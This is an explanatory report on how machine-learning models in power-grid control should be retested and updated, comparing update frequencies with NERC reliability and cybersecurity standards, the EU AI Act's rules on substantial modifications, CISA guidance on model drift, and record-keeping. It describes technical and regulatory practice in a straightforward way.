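Small updates keep a model current, and engineers can more easily find the cause when one goes wrong. But frequent updates leave less time to test each one. Suppose 2% of weekly updates contain a serious fault and a one-day test catches 80% of those faults. Suppose also that 5% of quarterly updates contain one, but a six-week test catches 98%. These invented rates give

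weekly: 52 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.21 serious faults a year

quarterly: 4 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.004 serious faults a year

The weekly policy would put a serious fault into service about once in five years, and the quarterly one about once in 250 years. To match the quarterly rate, the one-day test would have to catch 99.6% of faults. However, the quarterly policy's training data are six weeks old when it enters service and about 19 weeks old when its successor replaces it.

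Whether small, frequent updates or large, thoroughly tested ones are better depends on what harm an undetected fault could do. Engineers can correct a load forecast daily because they can cap the size of each correction and measure its error the next day. A faulty voltage policy can cause harm within minutes, so large, thoroughly tested updates suit it better.

Engineers can combine the two by testing a range of small changes in advance. If a coefficient may vary only between 0.97 and 1.03, they can run the full tests across that range once and then let it adapt daily without a new approval. Formal verification can treat the coefficient as one more input. Feng and colleagues describe a similar arrangement that US regulators proposed for medical software in 2019. A company would specify its planned changes and how it would check them, and could then make approved kinds of change without a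 separate review. On a grid, such an approval would have to end when the network changes, because the tests would be out of date.

If a controller is already making dangerous errors, operators should hand control to the fallback immediately. Engineers can then test the replacement at the normal pace instead of skipping stages to get it into service.

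## What do grid rules and AI laws require when a model is updated?

The main North American grid standards require companies to recheck their conventional models of power plants and networks at fixed intervals and after certain changes. From December 2027, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require providers of some machine-learning models to keep them accurate and reassess them after major changes. Neither the standards nor the Act sets a deadline for operators to retrain a machine-learning model.

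### How companies recheck conventional models

NERC's standards bind US companies only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) adopted two definitions that are also useful for learned models. Model verification means checking a model's structure and parameters against the equipment's design and settings, and model validation means comparing simulated results with measurements. An engineer who confirms that the right version of a neural network is running has verified the network but not validated it.

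The order also approved MOD-033-3, on models of the whole system, and MOD-026-2, on models of individual plants and some transmission equipment. MOD-026-2 merges two older standards, one on voltage controls and one on frequency controls, and strengthens the rules for inverter-based resources. The main deadlines are:

| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the planning model's power flows and its response to a local disturbance with actual behaviour | Planning coordinator | At least every 24 months |
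| Verify and validate a plant's model | Plant owner | Every ten years |
| Send an updated model after a change that alters how the plant responds to disturbances | Plant owner | 180 days |
| Accept or reject a plant's model | Transmission planner | 90 days |
| Answer a rejection | Plant owner | 90 days |

In NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), a late draft of MOD-026-2, the 180-day period starts when hardware, software, firmware, control mode or settings change. Perez's *MOD-026-2 Updates* (2026) describes the same 180-day rule and the ten-year interval in the adopted standard.

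Together, these deadlines can leave a planner without an accepted model of an updated plant for 450 days, or about 15 months, even if nobody misses one. If a solar farm's owner installs new inverter firmware, for example, the planner may receive a new model after 180 days and reject it 90 days later. The owner then has 90 days to reply, and the planner has another 90 to review the reply. A control policy trained on the planner's network model during that time would learn the plant's old response.

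The first deadlines are even longer. MOD-026-2 took effect on 1 April 2026, but most of its duties start on 1 April 2029. According to Perez, owners who last verified a model in mid-2016 can wait until then, almost 13 years later. An owner who changes a plant's response in November 2026 also has until April 2029, unless the Texas operator's own rules require an update sooner. Perez strongly recommends not waiting.

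Texas RE's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* explains that regulators included the older standards in their 2026 monitoring plan because models of inverter-based resources do not match real behaviour. Six US grid operators also objected to an exemption in the new standard that lets owners of existing plants omit a detailed model of fast electrical behaviour if the manufacturer no longer supports one. The operators argued that they couldn't accurately assess a grid with many inverters without such models. FERC kept the exemption, partly because owners would have to stress their plants to build the models, which could endanger the grid. Planners can use generic models instead, but a policy trained on those would need more checks against the real plants.

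These duties help keep the simulator accurate, but they do not test the controller that engineers train in it. The exception is a learned model inside a power plant's own controls. If refitting that model changes how the plant reacts to a disturbance, the refit counts as a software or setting change, and the owner has 180 days to supply a new plant model. With nightly refits, up to 180 of these periods would overlap. The draft standard lets the owner and the planner agree on a different timetable, and they would need one for nightly refits.

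### Does a retrained network count as a software change?

NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010 governs changes to control-centre software. Version 4 requires operators of the more important systems to keep a baseline record of operating systems, installed and custom software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document every change from that baseline, update the record within 30 days, and check that the change has not weakened security controls. For the highest-impact systems, which include the largest control centres, they must also test the change beforehand where feasible and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

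A new program that runs a different neural network clearly changes the baseline, but a nightly refit may change only a file of weights and leave the program and its version number the same. It is unclear from the text whether that file is part of the custom software. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a training company's blog post, says operators must document, test, review and approve each change to an AI model, but acknowledges that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for systems that learn or update often. This strict reading is sensible practice, but it is a vendor's opinion, not a ruling.

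Even under the strict reading, CIP-010 requires testing for security but not for accuracy. A policy that can no longer handle a winter peak would pass if it opened no new network ports and left access controls intact. The standard also covers only equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so a day-ahead forecaster on a separate computer may not be covered.

None of these NERC standards mentions machine learning. In April 2024, NERC told the US Department of Energy in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* that AI might help with voltage control, dispatch and forecasting, and could make protection settings adaptive. NERC said it would monitor the risks but did not propose a standard for AI.

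### Which grid models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the text adopted in 2024 includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. This definition seems to cover a security classifier that warns operators of overloads, but probably not a load forecaster used only to buy power.

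It is harder to determine whether a voltage policy is a safety component. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A fire alarm fits that description, but a controller that keeps voltages within limits is arguably necessary for the grid to function. A literal reading of the recital would therefore exclude a system whose failure could do great harm. The definition in Article 3 supports including it, and a recital cannot override an article.

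Article 6 also exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. A provider might claim this exemption for a classifier that selects which grid states need a full contingency analysis, although nobody would then analyse the states it misses. Any provider that claims the exemption must document the reasons.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

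### Accuracy, monitoring and substantial modifications

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum figure. For a security classifier, a useful declaration would give the rate of missed alarms for each important grid topology.

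If a system keeps learning in service, Article 15 also requires the provider to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a loop arises when operators act on a warning and prevent a failure, and the next model learns from the outcome that the dangerous state was safe. One way to comply would be to label those cases by simulating what would have happened without the operators' action.

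Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. This duty is the most relevant to drift because it applies even if nobody changes the model.

Under Article 43(4), a changed model needs a new conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) if the change is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

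For electricity systems, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. Under Article 25, an operator who substantially modifies a vendor's system takes on the provider's duties, so operators need to know which changes the vendor's assessment covers before they retrain a purchased model.

### A nightly refit and a new architecture

Take a security classifier in a control centre. In the first case, engineers refit its weights every night on newly labelled grid states, with the same inputs and structure. In the second, they replace it with a graph neural network, which also receives a map of the connections. A North American operator would have to consider the first two rows below, and a European one the third:

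| Rule | Nightly refit | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3 | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| CIP-010 | Unclear if only the weights file changes | Authorise, document and check security |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the provider planned the refits in advance | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |

To plan the refits in its documentation, the provider would have to describe what data the refits may use, how far the model may change, which tests each version must pass and what happens if a version fails. An unplanned refit is not automatically a substantial modification, because it may not affect compliance. But the provider can only establish this by testing the refitted model, so leaving refits out of the documentation saves little work.

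The new architecture will probably need a new assessment, since it can change accuracy and robustness in ways the original assessment did not cover. Changing the architecture could also bring an older classifier under the Act for the first time, because systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. These rules give operators a reason to keep refitting an old design after a better one becomes available.

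The rules leave a gap in a third case, when a new power line opens and the classifier needs retesting even though nobody has changed it. There is no substantial modification because the AI system is the same, and CIP-010 doesn't apply because the software is the same. A European provider still has to ensure consistent performance, but monitoring might take weeks to reveal a problem that a simulation could have found before the line opened.

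### Official guidance on drift

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more direct advice on AI in systems that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies, six of them outside the United States. The guidance names model drift as a risk and attributes it to new data that the training data did not represent, or to changes in the process itself.

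CISA recommends regular updates and continuous validation instead of a set interval. Engineers should test first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, and only then on the live system. Operators should set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and keep a known good state to restore. CISA also advises limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

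CISA advises operators to keep refining models with new data but also to validate them in simulation before deployment. It does not say how much testing a small change, such as the nightly refit, needs. A reasonable compromise would be to run an automated test of fixed cases every night and reserve the full testing sequence for larger changes.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers, proposes regulating AI by type. It would ban generative AI from autonomous control where failure has severe consequences, because generative models can respond differently to the same input. It describes other machine learning as potentially deterministic and therefore easier to verify. It would also restrict any AI that affects supply-demand balancing or grid reliability coordination.

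Determinism is useful for testing but does not prevent drift, because a frozen network will keep giving the same answer after the right answer has changed. The briefing is more persuasive on who bears the regulatory duties. US rules typically bind the companies that own and operate equipment, not its suppliers, whereas the AI Act places most duties on the provider. An American operator who wants a vendor's training history or test results must therefore obtain them by contract.

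### Can anyone reconstruct what a model did?

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file their AI policies and an inventory of every AI system they use. The order opens an inquiry that has no findings yet, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. Utilities have 60 days to respond, until mid-November. The commission will then compare their procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined goals, so it should include load forecasters as well as controllers.

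The commission's concerns include configuration errors and "functional brittleness", which could cover a model that fails when conditions change. An inventory would reveal this problem only if utilities also reported when they last trained and tested each model, and what data they used.

Most utilities may lack the records to prove that drift caused an incident. An expert told Wilden that most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding.

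CISA recommends logging inputs, outputs and times, and recording the AI system under its own identity, separate from staff and other machines. For a controller, the log should also identify the versions of the model, the safety layer and the network model used for each action. Storage is a minor obstacle, since recording 3,400 line flows and 1,200 voltages every five minutes, at 8 bytes each, takes about 4 GB a year.

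The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for tracking drift, because seasonal comparisons need more than a year of records. The MOD-026-2 draft requires companies to keep their evidence of compliance since the last audit, but this evidence covers plant models, not a controller's decisions. Operators would benefit from keeping decision logs for several years, and every approved model version for as long as its successors are in use.

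### Fixed dates, thresholds or an approved procedure

Regulators could extend these rules to learned controllers in three ways. The first is to set fixed dates for retesting, as NERC does for conventional models. Auditors can easily check whether a company has met a date, and models get retested even when nobody suspects a problem. But the grid can change between tests, and with a test every 24 months, a fault that appears at a random time lasts 12 months on average before the test finds it. In the earlier cost example, the best interval for an automated test was 8.5 days. Using a short interval for every model would be wasteful, because a battery forecast and a security classifier lose accuracy at different rates.

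Performance thresholds, such as those CISA recommends for returning to conventional control, tie the response to actual harm. They work well for forecasts, whose errors soon become known, but may trigger a response too late for rare failures, such as a classifier's missed alarms. The measure may also be badly chosen, deliberately or by mistake, since the average forecast error can stay within its limit while reserve shortfalls become more common.

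Under the third approach, a regulator approves an update procedure in advance, and the operator can then make any update within its limits. The AI Act treats planned changes similarly, except that for electricity systems the provider assesses its own plan. The third approach is the only one that makes frequent updates practical while still requiring tests before each one. Its weakness is that the regulator approves models before they exist, for a grid that will have changed. Updates that each look acceptable can also add up to a large decline in performance, as in the medical-software simulation by Feng and colleagues.

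For models that need frequent updates, it still seems best to approve the update procedure rather than each version, provided that the procedure compares each new version with all earlier approved ones and that approval lapses when the network changes. Thresholds can trigger the fallback while the model is in service, and a fixed review date can ensure that someone outside the operator's team reviews the tests. For a control policy that engineers retrain only once or twice a year, approving each version would be simpler and probably safer.

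According to the suppliers' briefing, companies hesitate to invest because they lack regulatory guidance. An operator who cannot tell whether a refit needs approval may also leave an outdated model in service, even if a tested replacement is ready.
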